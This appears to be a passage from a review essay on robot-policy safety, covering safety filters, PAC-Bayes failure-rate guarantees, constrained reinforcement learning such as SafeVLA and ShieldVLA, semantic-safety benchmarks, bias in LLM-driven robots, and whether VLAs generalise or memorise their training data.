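The barrier rule for the hand lets the arm stand still at the limit, but a robot that is balancing or holding a load cannot always stop safely. For such cases, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a "minimum-risk transition" that suits the task. An engineer can also define a margin for balance and have the filter enforce it along with the others. The rules may then conflict, for example if the robot can only prevent a fall by stepping into a person. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot should do, because proofs about the individual margins cannot settle that.

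An arm can also get stuck without touching anything. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues call an action a "safe dead end" if it passes the safety check but leaves the policy with no way to finish the task safely. They propose multiplying the policy's probability for each action by the chance of finishing safely after it. Suppose a policy gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three actions that all pass the check, and the chances of finishing safely after them are 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0, 0.15 and 0.09, so the robot should take the second action, although the policy favours the first.

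A robot cannot calculate these chances exactly while it works. The group's practical method, VICS-G, steps in mainly when the policy is about to repeat an action that has just failed or led to a collision. It compares up to 13 possible actions, using the policy's own preference, the predicted safety of the next move, and a rough score, based on recent events, for what may follow. The group tested it on three simulated household tasks, each with an ordinary policy and one trained for safety. Compared with the policy alone, VICS-G lowered the average safety cost, a running penalty for unsafe events, by 1.9% to 57.5%. The table shows results for two of the tasks with the ordinary policy.

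| Task | Method | Task success | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | Policy alone | 78.0% | 7.97 |
| | Check on the next move only | 67.5% | 0.93 |
| | VICS-G | 75.5% | 3.39 |
| Fetching an object | Policy alone | 48.8% | 15.05 |
| | Check on the next move only | 30.8% | 2.97 |
| | VICS-G | 51.2% | 10.78 |

Checking only the next move prevented far more unsafe events, but the robot finished fewer tasks and its attempts ended sooner. A hospital would probably prefer that method to VICS-G, whose safety cost remains above 10 per fetching attempt. The evidence that looking ahead caused the improvement is mixed. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the score for what may follow and kept the rest of the method, the average safety cost was higher in four of the six settings but lower when the ordinary policy searched for an object. In a separate experiment, they simulated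 four possible futures for each action at one early decision. Attempts that succeeded without any safety cost rose from 48 to 52 out of 172, which could easily be luck.

### Guarantees for new environments

A barrier function limits harm but does not guarantee that the robot will finish its task in a room it has never seen. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) adapted PAC-Bayes, a statistical theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), to give an upper limit on a robot's average failure rate in new environments, which can be rooms, obstacle courses or objects to grasp.

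The engineer starts with a probability distribution over policies, chosen before looking at the training environments. Training in *N* environments shifts this distribution, and the robot draws its policy from the result. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the average failure rate in new environments is at most

*F* + √[(*K* + ln(2√*N*/*δ*)) / (2*N*)]

Here *F* is the average failure rate in the training environments, and *K*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution from its starting point. The penalty for a large *K* reflects the risk that the policy has adapted to quirks of those environments.

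Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its training rooms, *K* is 5 and *δ* is 1%. The limit on its failure rate is 30% with 100 rooms, 13% with 1,000 and 8% with 10,000. If *K* were 100, the limit for 1,000 rooms would be 28%. Fine-tuning a whole VLA could change so many parameters that *K* would be large enough to make the limit useless.

Ren, Veer and Majumdar (*Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, 2020) keep *K* manageable by training in two stages. They first train a network to imitate demonstrations, giving it a short list of numbers as an extra input. These numbers might determine where on the rim the robot grips a mug. They then freeze the network and use new environments to adjust only the distribution of those numbers. The guarantee depends on the environments in the second stage, so it holds even if the original demonstrations were unrepresentative.

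With 1,000 simulated training environments, Majumdar and colleagues guaranteed that a drone would get through at least 88.6% of new obstacle courses on average without a collision. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. For a simulated arm trained on 2,000 objects, the guaranteed grasp success rate was 70.6%. These guarantees are useful for comparing policies, but a drone that crashes on one course in nine would still meet the 88.6% guarantee.

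An engineer with plenty of environments can often get a tighter limit on the failure rate by keeping some out of training and testing the robot in them. If the robot failed in 50 of 1,000 held-out rooms, its true failure rate would be below about 7% with 99% confidence, compared with the 13% above. PAC-Bayes is more useful when environments are scarce, because it can use the same ones for both training and the guarantee.

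Both calculations assume that the new environments come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, therefore treats the way the data were generated as central to whether a guarantee is meaningful. If a company samples 1,000 flats in one city and then sells the robot for use in farmhouses, the 13% figure does not apply there. Majumdar and colleagues extend their method to new environments from a different distribution, but any such guarantee needs a limit on how different those environments can be. Even within the original city, the 13% is an average over flats, so a robot that fails every time in one flat in ten could still meet it.

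## The case for training safety and human values into the policy

A safety filter does not change the policy it guards, so a VLA may keep outputting actions that the filter forbids. Some researchers therefore want the policy itself to learn safe behaviour. Developers would label unsafe behaviour in the training data, penalise it in the training objective, and count a task completed unsafely as a failure in tests.

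Supporters of this view can point to harms that limits on distance or speed would not prevent, such as a robot serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Ordinary training also does little to make a robot careful. For example, neither the behaviour cloning objective nor the success rate measures how hard the gripper presses on a shelf.

### A budget for unsafe events

The usual way to train safety into a policy is constrained reinforcement learning. At each step *t* the robot receives a reward *r* for progress on the task and a cost *c* for anything unsafe, such as touching an obstacle. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of *γ*^*t* × *r*, provided that the expected sum of *γ*^*t* × *c* is at most a limit *d*. The discount *γ* is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less.

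The training procedure turns the budget into a penalty, maximising the reward minus the cost multiplied by a weight *λ*. After each round of practice, it raises *λ* if the average cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under.

Suppose a robot can fetch a cup in two ways. Reaching past a glass earns a reward of 10, but the arm knocks the glass, which adds a cost of 4. Going round the glass earns 9 with no cost. With the weight *λ* on cost at 0.1, reaching past scores 9.6, so the robot learns to reach past. If the budget is 1, the average cost of 4 exceeds it and the weight rises. Once the weight passes 0.25, going round scores better, so the robot switches to that route. The cost is now under budget, so the weight falls, and the robot may go back to knocking the glass. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such swings among the method's known weaknesses.

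Borong Zhang and colleagues applied constrained training to VLAs in SafeVLA, presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, describe it as one of the first methods of its kind. Zhang's group trained the policy in Safety-CHORES, simulated indoor tasks in which a mobile robot finds or fetches objects among hazards such as blind spots, fragile items and dangerous equipment. In Tayal and Nambi's later tests of the finding task, SafeVLA had an average safety cost of 1.82 per attempt, against 13.2 for a VLA with ordinary fine-tuning. SafeVLA reached the goal without any violation in 59% of attempts, against 45% for the other VLA.

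### Why an average can hide a severe event

In the cup example, the best policy within the budget knocks the glass in one attempt out of four. Its average cost is exactly 1 and its average reward is 9.25, compared with 9 for always going round. The budget limits how often the robot may do harm, but training pushes the robot to use all of it.

The same arithmetic applies to worse events. If crushing a hand has a cost of 1,000 and the budget is 1, an otherwise harmless robot can crush a hand once in 1,000 attempts and stay within budget. At 200 tasks a day, that would happen every five days. A larger cost or a smaller budget makes the event rarer, but only a budget of zero forbids it, and we cannot verify during training that a robot meets a budget of zero. An event that happens once in 100,000 attempts will probably not occur in 10,000 practice attempts, so it will probably add nothing to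 the measured cost. Discounting can also make later events count for very little. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, a collision 500 steps into a task adds less than a hundredth as much as the same collision at the start.

Tayal and Nambi say that limits on expected cost often leave "occasional but critical violations". Hu and colleagues object that a policy trained this way has no mechanism for enforcing a boundary while it operates, which is partly why they developed their run-time filter.

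### Judging by the worst moment

ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi's own method, judges a situation by the worst moment that lies ahead. Suppose a robot must keep a minimum distance from a hand, and even its safest course would give margins of 15 cm, −1 cm and 20 cm at the next three moments. The average margin is about 11 cm, but the worst is negative, so the situation counts as unsafe. The training has three parts:

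1. A vision-language model rates camera images from practice runs on several questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. The researchers calibrate the ratings against a single label for each run, which records whether anything unsafe happened in it.
2. A second network, the critic, uses the ratings to estimate the worst margin ahead for each situation and action.
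3. Where the critic estimates that the robot can stay safe, training uses the task reward alone. Elsewhere it ignores the task and pushes the policy towards actions that the critic rates as safer.

The finished policy runs without a filter. Tayal and Nambi compared it with SafeVLA and with ordinary fine-tuning in five simulated settings, with 200 attempts in each. An attempt counted as a safe success only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. Each cell gives the safe success rate, then the average safety cost.

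| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car round obstacles | 8%, cost 45.7 | 22%, cost 2.66 | 32%, cost 1.30 |
| Driving a small wheeled robot through a cluttered room | 30%, cost 22.2 | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.90 |
| Finding an object (Safety-CHORES) | 45%, cost 13.2 | 59%, cost 1.82 | 68%, cost 1.44 |
| Fetching an object (Safety-CHORES) | 15%, cost 14.1 | 34%, cost 8.98 | 49%, cost 5.50 |
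| Reaching past a post with an arm | 10%, cost 45.0 | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA cut the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The success figure matches their table, but the cost reductions in the table's five rows average about 47%.

Separating safe from unsafe situations seems to matter. On the wheeled robot, using the same critic as an ordinary penalty everywhere reduced safe success from 54% to 33%. ShieldVLA also coped better with one kind of distribution shift. When the colours in that robot's surroundings changed, SafeVLA's cost rose from 14.6 to 22.6, while ShieldVLA's rose from 6.9 to 7.8.

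Even so, the best result in the table is a safe success in about two attempts out of three, and every cost is above zero. The critic is also learned, and it needs practice runs that come close to violations. Tayal and Nambi say these are hard to obtain where unsafe events are very rare. The critic is therefore least likely to have learned about the rare, severe accidents that an average cost hides.

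### Practising in a world model

A practical drawback of constrained training is that a robot can learn how harmful a collision is only by colliding. *SafeDojo* (2026), from Peking University and four other institutions, has the policy practice in a learned world model instead. One network judges the policy's progress from the world model's predicted video, and another estimates the chance of contact at each step. The method scores an attempt's risk as the average over its 16 riskiest steps, so a short dangerous moment counts for more than it would in an average over the whole attempt.

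The group tested SafeDojo on the simulated LIBERO tasks with obstacles that Hu and colleagues used for AEGIS, their run-time filter. It trained the policies only with obstacles near the target, but also tested them with obstacles farther away but still in the arm's path. All the methods started from the same VLA, which the group fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

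| Method | Obstacles near the target | Obstacles along the path (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-free demonstrations only | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| The same policy with the AEGIS filter | 28.5% | 30.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without safety costs | 39.9% | 43.3% |
| SafeVLA | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 49.6% |

In the new arrangement, SafeDojo and SafeVLA tied. Where SafeDojo led, it was mainly because it finished more tasks. About 17% of successes involved a collision for both SafeDojo and SafeVLA, compared with 25% for the policy that learned only from demonstrations.

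The filter's poor result is harder to interpret. Hu et al. and Wilkinson et al. both found that AEGIS raised task success with π0.5, but in SafeDojo's comparison it lowered task success from 52% to 32%. A filter's value evidently depends on how the policy responds to being corrected. SafeDojo's developers also ran the comparison themselves, so it is weak evidence that training generally works better than filtering.

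SafeDojo was sensitive to the starting value of its penalty weight. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6, because training was too short for the weight to adapt fully. On a real arm, SafeDojo averaged 70% safe success over five tasks, the highest of the methods tested, though there were few trials. The selected policy's predicted cost was 0.10, below the safety limit of 0.2, but the researchers warn that this does not show that the robot would meet the limit in use.

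### Skilled robots that are not careful

Fan and colleagues tested whether skilled robots are also careful, as someone who trusts broad data might expect. They ran 24 VLAs on two standard simulated benchmarks, one of tabletop tasks and one of kitchen tasks. They left the tasks unchanged and checked each attempt against eight kinds of rule. For example, a robot should not press on anything with more than 200 newtons (roughly the weight of 20 kg), move an object that isn't part of the task by more than 5 mm, or tilt what it carries by more than 15°. They dropped a rule where the task requires breaking it, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

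Fifteen policies had tabletop success rates above 90% but broke a rule in 18% to 28% of attempts. In the kitchen, each policy broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful attempts. The most successful kitchen policy was Xiaomi-Robotics-1, whose developers trained it on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. It succeeded nearly twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy (81.9% against 43.1%) but followed the rules no more often (50.1% against 52.0%).

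Skill does make a policy somewhat safer. Across 18,000 attempts, 58% of the failures broke a rule, compared with 22% of the successes. But among policies doing the same group of tasks, a policy's success ranking only weakly predicted its safety ranking.

The rules are strict and can count harmless events as violations, such as a salt shaker moving 6 mm. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule, so the fault may lie in the task. Simulated contact forces are also unreliable. Fan and colleagues found that moderate changes to the limits mostly left the ranking of policies intact, but the absolute rates depend on the limits. In a small trial on a real arm, where they could check only two kinds of rule, 4 of 26 successes were still unsafe.

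They then used the same checks to train a policy. From 1,600 attempts by π0.5, they made 607 pairs in which the robot began from the same position and succeeded both times, once safely and once not. Training made the safe attempt in each pair more likely. Averaged over three training runs, the share of attempts that kept to the rules rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. This result covers one policy and one set of tasks, but it shows that many of the violations were avoidable. Training on success alone could not have taught the difference, because both attempts in every pair had succeeded.

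A warning in words may not be enough either. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid by writing code. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that, in a separate experiment, the company's researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The seven included GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the best score in the main test. The breakages may reflect clumsiness more than disregard for the warning, because the models struggled to grasp anything. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack. Developers need to know the cause because better hand control would help a clumsy robot, but a careless one also needs a reason to slow down.

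### Knowing that an act is harmful

A robot also has to know what to be careful with. Researchers at Google DeepMind use the term semantic safety for the common-sense limits that nobody could list in full. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not pointing a knife at a person.

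Their benchmark, ASIMOV, tests whether a model can identify undesirable instructions. To obtain dangerous scenes without staging them, the researchers start with an image of an ordinary home or office. A vision-language model suggests a change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator edits the image to match. The vision-language model then writes a context and several instructions, some harmless and some not. Other questions are based on hospital injury reports. The correct answer can depend on the context. A demolition robot might reasonably pick up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table, but a robot butler clearing up after dinner should not.

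The same process produces rules, which the researchers collect into a constitution, a list in ordinary language that they place at the start of the model's instructions. Given one such list, Google's Gemini model rejected an instruction to leave a kitchen with the stove on. It cited the rule about fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first.

With one generated constitution, the model's judgments agreed with people's in 68.7% of cases. After an automatic procedure amended the rules to make them more nuanced, which also tended to make them more general, agreement rose to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, better than human-written rules or no rules, but the model still disagreed with people about nearly one instruction in six. Short constitutions depend more on the underlying model's judgment, and long, detailed ones held up better when the researchers used a compromised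 model. People can also get around safeguards that consist only of instructions.

In September 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) tested the leading models of the time on a harder version of the test, with text, images and video. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury from a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. Models did worse still when they had to respect a robot's physical limits. Given a picture and a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", they pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

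Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on just 200 more pictures with rules. They taught it to list every object and check each one against the rule before answering, and they penalised answers that pointed to a forbidden object. Its violation rate fell below that of every major model they had tested, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy. This gives some support to the view that safety belongs in training, but the new pictures came from the same process as the test pictures, so the gain might be smaller with photographs of real kitchens.

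The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, dates from July 2026. It tests whether a model that directs a VLA refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google released the benchmark with a model for this role, Gemini Robotics ER 2. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), Google reports that the model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear, and that it scored better than other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people. Yet in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare or transport.

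Current models from other companies also often get safety decisions wrong. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) contains 1,632 safety tasks for models that control robots. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, got the complete decision right in 56.1% of tasks about a single moment and 61.5% of those about a sequence of events. Question-and-answer tests also leave out what happens when a robot acts, and a model can have the relevant fact and still break things, as the fragile dish showed. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) calls static text tests a useful but limited guide to embodied systems.

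### Whose values

Each of these methods depends on somebody's judgment of what matters. Tayal and Nambi weighted each safety question by hand, giving contact a 5 and room to manoeuvre a 3. Fan and colleagues took their force limit from an industrial standard for robots that work beside people. In ASIMOV, people label an instruction as desirable or undesirable, and the majority decides.

For the 2025 version, Jindal and colleagues asked five people about each item and discarded items on which the raters disagreed too much. This makes the answers dependable, but it also removes many cases in which reasonable people want different things. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with most people about fairly clear cases. It gives little indication of how a robot would act in a home where one person wants the medicine within reach and another wants it locked away.

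Developers can also collect preferences by asking people to compare pairs of behaviours and training the model towards the preferred ones, or by inviting a group to help write the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues do not propose one constitution for all robots, because the rules have to suit local laws, cultures and institutions. They favour written rules because people can read and change them, which is much harder with preferences stored in a network's parameters. A care home could change a rule about entering bedrooms, although somebody would still have to decide whose wishes to follow when a resident and a worried relative disagree.

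A robot's policy can also pick up values that nobody chose, from the language model it is built on. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked several highly rated language models to make decisions a robot might face, such as how close to stand to someone, what facial expression to show and whom to help. The models' answers varied with people's identities. They labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "european" or "able-bodied" people. The models also accepted harmful instructions, including one to take away people's mobility aids, and every model failed the tests.

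Those models are now more than two years old, and they were tested on their written answers, not in working robots. Newer models may do better, but the safety scores above would not show it. A robot can serve disabled people last, or keep further away from them, without causing a collision or raising its average safety cost. To detect this, evaluators would have to compare how the robot treats different groups.

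Run-time filters can have this problem too, since many depend on a detector to find the people they protect. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which the person detectors of social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. They would treat a robot that fails such an evaluation as unsafe to deploy until its developers have found and fixed the cause. They suggest that a general-purpose robot that cannot pass may be better tested and approved for a narrower setting.

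## Do robot policies generalise or repeat their training data?

Supporters of training on broad data expect a robot to recombine what it has learned into actions that nobody recorded. Sceptics suspect that it mostly replays the recordings that look most like the scene in front of it. In a familiar kitchen the robot would put a cup in the sink either way, so a high success rate there doesn't show which view is right. The difference appears when the robot works somewhere its developers never filmed, which is where most buyers would want to use it.

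### Why a near-perfect LIBERO score means little

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tabletop tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a basket or two moka pots on a stove. Developers usually fine-tune a policy on recordings of these tasks and then test it on the same tasks with the objects in slightly different places. A policy could therefore score well by learning roughly one path for each task.

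Before building *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, its developers tested high-scoring policies with simple changes to the tasks. When they replaced or removed the target object, the robot still made its usual grasp. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless symbols, the robot moved almost exactly as before. When they moved the target, the robot reached to where the target had usually been in training.

This looks like memorisation, but the developers caution that such failures alone do not prove it. A robot might have a general skill for grasping tins and still reach for the wrong place because its vision network handles the altered image badly.

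They then ran 17 policies on eight of the tasks, two from each group, under the 22 static and 20 runtime shifts. Success rates on the unchanged tasks ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Static shifts lowered them to between 33.9% and 71.2%, a mean loss of about 32 percentage points, and runtime shifts lowered them to between 35.3% and 81.8%, a mean loss of 26.5 points.

The ordinary LIBERO score identifies weak policies, since the two with the lowest scores also did worst under both types of shift. It is much less useful for comparing good policies. Twelve policies scored above 90% on the unchanged tasks, but their success under runtime shifts ranged from 61.0% to 81.8%. FastWAM, a world-action model, beat the VLA π0.5 on the unchanged tasks but did worse once conditions changed. LingBot-VA, also a world-action model, scored highest both on the unchanged tasks and under runtime shifts.

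| Condition | π0.5 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged tasks | 93.3% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| All runtime shifts | 73.8% | 70.1% | 81.8% |
| All static shifts | 66.7% | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| Static: object positions, sizes and obstacles | 60.7% | 43.8% | 52.2% |
| Static: clutter, lookalikes and scenery | 83.9% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| Static: camera angle, lens and image quality | 43.3% | 5.2% | 35.7% |
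| Static: timing of commands | 0.8% | 2.8% | 86.7% |
| Static: robot's starting pose and calibration | 85.0% | 87.5% | 98.3% |
| Static: reworded instruction | 93.3% | 90.3% | 97.1% |

Much of FastWAM's static loss comes from changes to its camera images. With noise, blur or similar damage to the images, it succeeded in about 10% of attempts, against 92% for π0.5. But π0.5 failed every attempt in all four groups of tasks when the developers shifted the camera before the start.

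Not all of these failures come from memorising training data. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of attempts when the developers altered the timing of commands, but a robot that understood the task perfectly could also fail that test. The good scores with reworded instructions are also hard to interpret, because rewording doesn't affect a policy that ignores its instructions.

The result that most suggests repetition comes from tests with replaced objects. In tasks where the robot puts groceries in a basket, the developers swapped the target for another item of the same kind. Fifteen policies then failed every attempt, but the task was possible, since LingBot-VA succeeded 75% of the time. Nearly all of the fifteen succeeded when only the object's colour changed. However, π0.5 succeeded in 85% of attempts with a replaced bowl in a different group of tasks, so it had not simply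 memorised one shape for everything.

### Does the robot use new images?

A robot policy that replays recorded demonstrations should rarely need new camera images. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested this by freezing the images for about an eighth of the task, starting just before a change introduced during the run, and did the same in runs where nothing changed. If a policy uses new images to respond to a change, freezing them should hurt its performance more in the runs with a change.

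On average, freezing the images reduced the success rates of all five policies tested by less when something had changed than when nothing had. The difference was between 4 and 20 percentage points. Part of it is an artefact of low success rates with live images. When nothing changed, freezing the images cut the success rate of a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to 45.6%. When the target moved, the policy succeeded only 5.4% of the time with live images, so freezing them could not lower its success rate by more than 5.4 points.

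The results for single shifts show that the same policy can respond well to one unexpected change and badly to another. When an obstacle appeared in the arm's path, four of the five policies did better with frozen images than with live ones. π0.5 succeeded in 41% of attempts with frozen images and 21% with live ones, and Cosmos Policy in 50% and 9%. The unfamiliar image apparently disrupted movements that would otherwise have worked. But when the object dropped on the way, π0.5 succeeded in 65% of attempts with live images and 19% with frozen ones, so it was using the live images to find the object and go back for it.

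Looking more often did not help much either. Averaged over five shifts, the robots succeeded in 21.6% of attempts when they carried out each predicted sequence of actions in full, 24.1% when they looked again halfway through, and 19.2% when they looked again after an eighth of the sequence.

### Several changes at once

Several things usually change at once in a home. π0.5 recovered from a dropped object in 65% of attempts, and restating the instruction during the task did not affect its performance. If the two effects were independent, it should have succeeded in about 62% of attempts when both happened, but it succeeded in 17.5%.

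Other combinations gave even lower scores, but some of these seem to reflect faults in the test. One combination changes both the opening into which the robot must fit the object and the object's colour. All five policies scored between 69.6% and 99.2% with either change alone, but between 9.2% and 12.9% with both. It is odd that such different policies scored so similarly, and their scores are close to the one in eight that a policy would get by always completing one of the eight tasks and never the others. The combined scenes may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible. In another pair, π0.5 did far better with a blocked destination and a displaced arm (73.8%) than with the blocked destination alone (19.8%), so the combined tests cannot simply have added one change to the other. The developers' six rounds of human checks covered the 1,648 scenes with a single shift.

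### Training on shifted examples

Examples of a shift in some tasks helped a policy handle the same shift in others, which should not happen if policies only repeat their data. The group fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 ordinary recordings and 800 that covered five kinds of shift, then tested it under those kinds of shift on eight tasks missing from the shifted recordings. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%.

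| Kind of shift | π0.5 | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Robot's pose | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Camera position | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Target object's position | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Container's position | 71.0% | 73.2% |

More than two-thirds of the gain comes from obstacles. The robot learned to go round them in some tasks and did so in others, which is generalisation. However, the ordinary recordings covered all 40 LIBERO tasks, including the eight in the test, so the robot was combining a task it knew with a kind of disturbance it knew. Learning to handle camera changes transferred poorly, perhaps because a new viewpoint changes how every pixel relates to every movement.

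### Shortcuts in mixed datasets

A policy can also fail to generalise because its data let it succeed in training for the wrong reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, the dataset pooled from many laboratories. Each picked up a can of coke instead, a task from a different part of the dataset.

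Shortcut learning means relying on features that correlate with the right action in training but do not cause it. Each laboratory films a few tasks of its own, with its own background and camera position. A network can therefore infer the likely tasks from the background and predict the demonstrator's movements without using the instruction. Images also differ more between laboratories than instructions do, which makes the background easier to learn from.

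Xing and colleagues put a number on this. Suppose a dataset has two parts of equal size, with no tasks or backgrounds in common, and that tasks and backgrounds vary independently within each part. Their measure of how much the background reveals about the task, from 0 to 1, is then

4 / (*C* + 4)

Here *C* is the sum of four entropies, in bits, which measure the variety of tasks and of backgrounds in each of the two parts. For *n* equally common options, the entropy is log₂ *n*. If each part shows one task against one background, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1, so the background fully identifies the task. If each part has eight tasks and eight backgrounds, each entropy is 3 bits, *C* is 12 and the measure falls to 0.25. Sharing tasks or backgrounds between the parts lowers the measure's upper limit further.

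To test the idea, the group built LIBERO datasets in two halves, each showing objects in different positions and from a different range of camera angles. They then tested the policies on the positions from one half with the camera angles from the other. When each half was narrow and the two were far apart, the policies chose the task by camera angle, so they did the wrong one and never succeeded. Widening the range of angles or bringing the halves closer together reduced the error for all three policies tested, including the VLA π0, which had made the same error despite pretraining on large robot datasets.

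More varied training data can also make a policy generalise worse. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success with swapped pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The extra viewpoints had only made the camera angle a more precise indicator of the task.

They fine-tuned π0 for a real arm on recordings of two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and tested it with the viewpoints swapped. One remedy they tried was to add recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, to link the two halves of the data. The other was to use an image generator to show each object from the other object's viewpoint. People scored from 0 to 1 how strongly the viewpoint led the robot to do the wrong task.

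| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the opposite viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The robot learned nothing about the first two objects from the third except that the camera position did not matter. This partly supports the case for broad data. A modest amount of well-chosen data removed the fault, but adding more datasets with the same structure could make it worse. Xing and colleagues advise collectors to hold constant the factors they cannot vary properly and to vary the others independently of one another. Their real-world test was small, and they did not identify which shortcuts policies trained on all of Open X-Embodiment use.

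Physical Intelligence has since tested for this kind of fault in its newer VLA, π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). In the company's recordings, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, π0.7 followed the instruction much more often than the company's earlier models. The recordings also showed food being moved only from the fridge to the microwave. To move it the other way, π0.7 needed help from a second model that generated pictures of each intermediate goal.

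### MolmoBot and the missing benefit of more rooms

The power law that Tsinghua researchers found in 2024 implies that varied environments are the main route to generalisation. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reports the opposite for one task. Its developers trained a VLA called MolmoBot entirely on simulated demonstrations that a program generated. When tested on moving objects into containers or onto surfaces in four real rooms, MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials, against 39.2% for π0.5. Its training data included no images from a real robot's camera, so it cannot have been replaying recordings of those rooms.

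The developers then trained separate versions on picking up an object, changing one property of the training data at a time. Success improved steadily as the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000. With 50,000 demonstrations, increasing the number of object types from 10 to 100 helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot. Increasing the number of environments had little effect in simulation or on the real robot.

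The real tests had 30 attempts per policy, so noise could hide a benefit. Fifteen successes in 30 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 31% to 69%. The simulated tests were larger but also showed no clear trend.

The developers' first explanation is that each simulated environment has several rooms, so the training data contain many more different-looking workplaces than environments. The program also changed the lighting, surface textures and camera position between episodes. If the smallest training set already contained hundreds of distinct scenes, the Tsinghua power law would predict little further gain, because most of the improvement it describes came within the first 32 environments. The Ai2 group says it may need to test smaller numbers of environments to establish the trend.

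They also suggest that the policy's pretrained vision network already handles new backgrounds. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Tsinghua policies also started from a pretrained vision network and still improved with every doubling. The task may matter more. To pass the real test, the robot only had to lift an object about two centimetres off the table, which depends on the object's shape and hardly at all on the room. The shortcuts that Xing and colleagues describe also cannot arise with a single task, because the background can't indicate which task to do.

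Counting and simulation therefore seem the most likely reasons for the disagreement. The Ai2 group could easily check this by generating datasets with 1, 2, 4 and up to 32 rooms, once with random lighting, textures and cameras and once without. If success rises steeply with the number of rooms only when the randomisation is off, varied environments matter, as the Tsinghua group found, and a simulator can supply much of that variety from a few rooms.

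### The air fryer

Developers know exactly what they put into simulated training data, but they may not know everything in a large collection of real recordings, as π0.7 shows. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, presents a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as an early sign that the model can recombine skills. Nobody at the company had collected demonstrations of the task. Given only the instruction, the robot did part of it after a few false starts. It did much better when a person coached it with spoken steps such as "open the air fryer". The company then used the coaching sessions, with no new teleoperation, to train a higher-level policy that issued the steps itself.

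After "a lot of searching" in the training data for the source of this ability, the company's staff found two of their own recordings, in which a robot pushes an air fryer's basket in or moves the basket along a counter, and some material from the public DROID dataset. They considered these quite different from what their robot did.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes the novelty of the sweet-potato task. In the DROID clip, an arm does something close to it, opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. According to The Decoder, Physical Intelligence argues that generalisation means recombining familiar pieces, and that in practice it makes no difference whether a skill is new or remixed.

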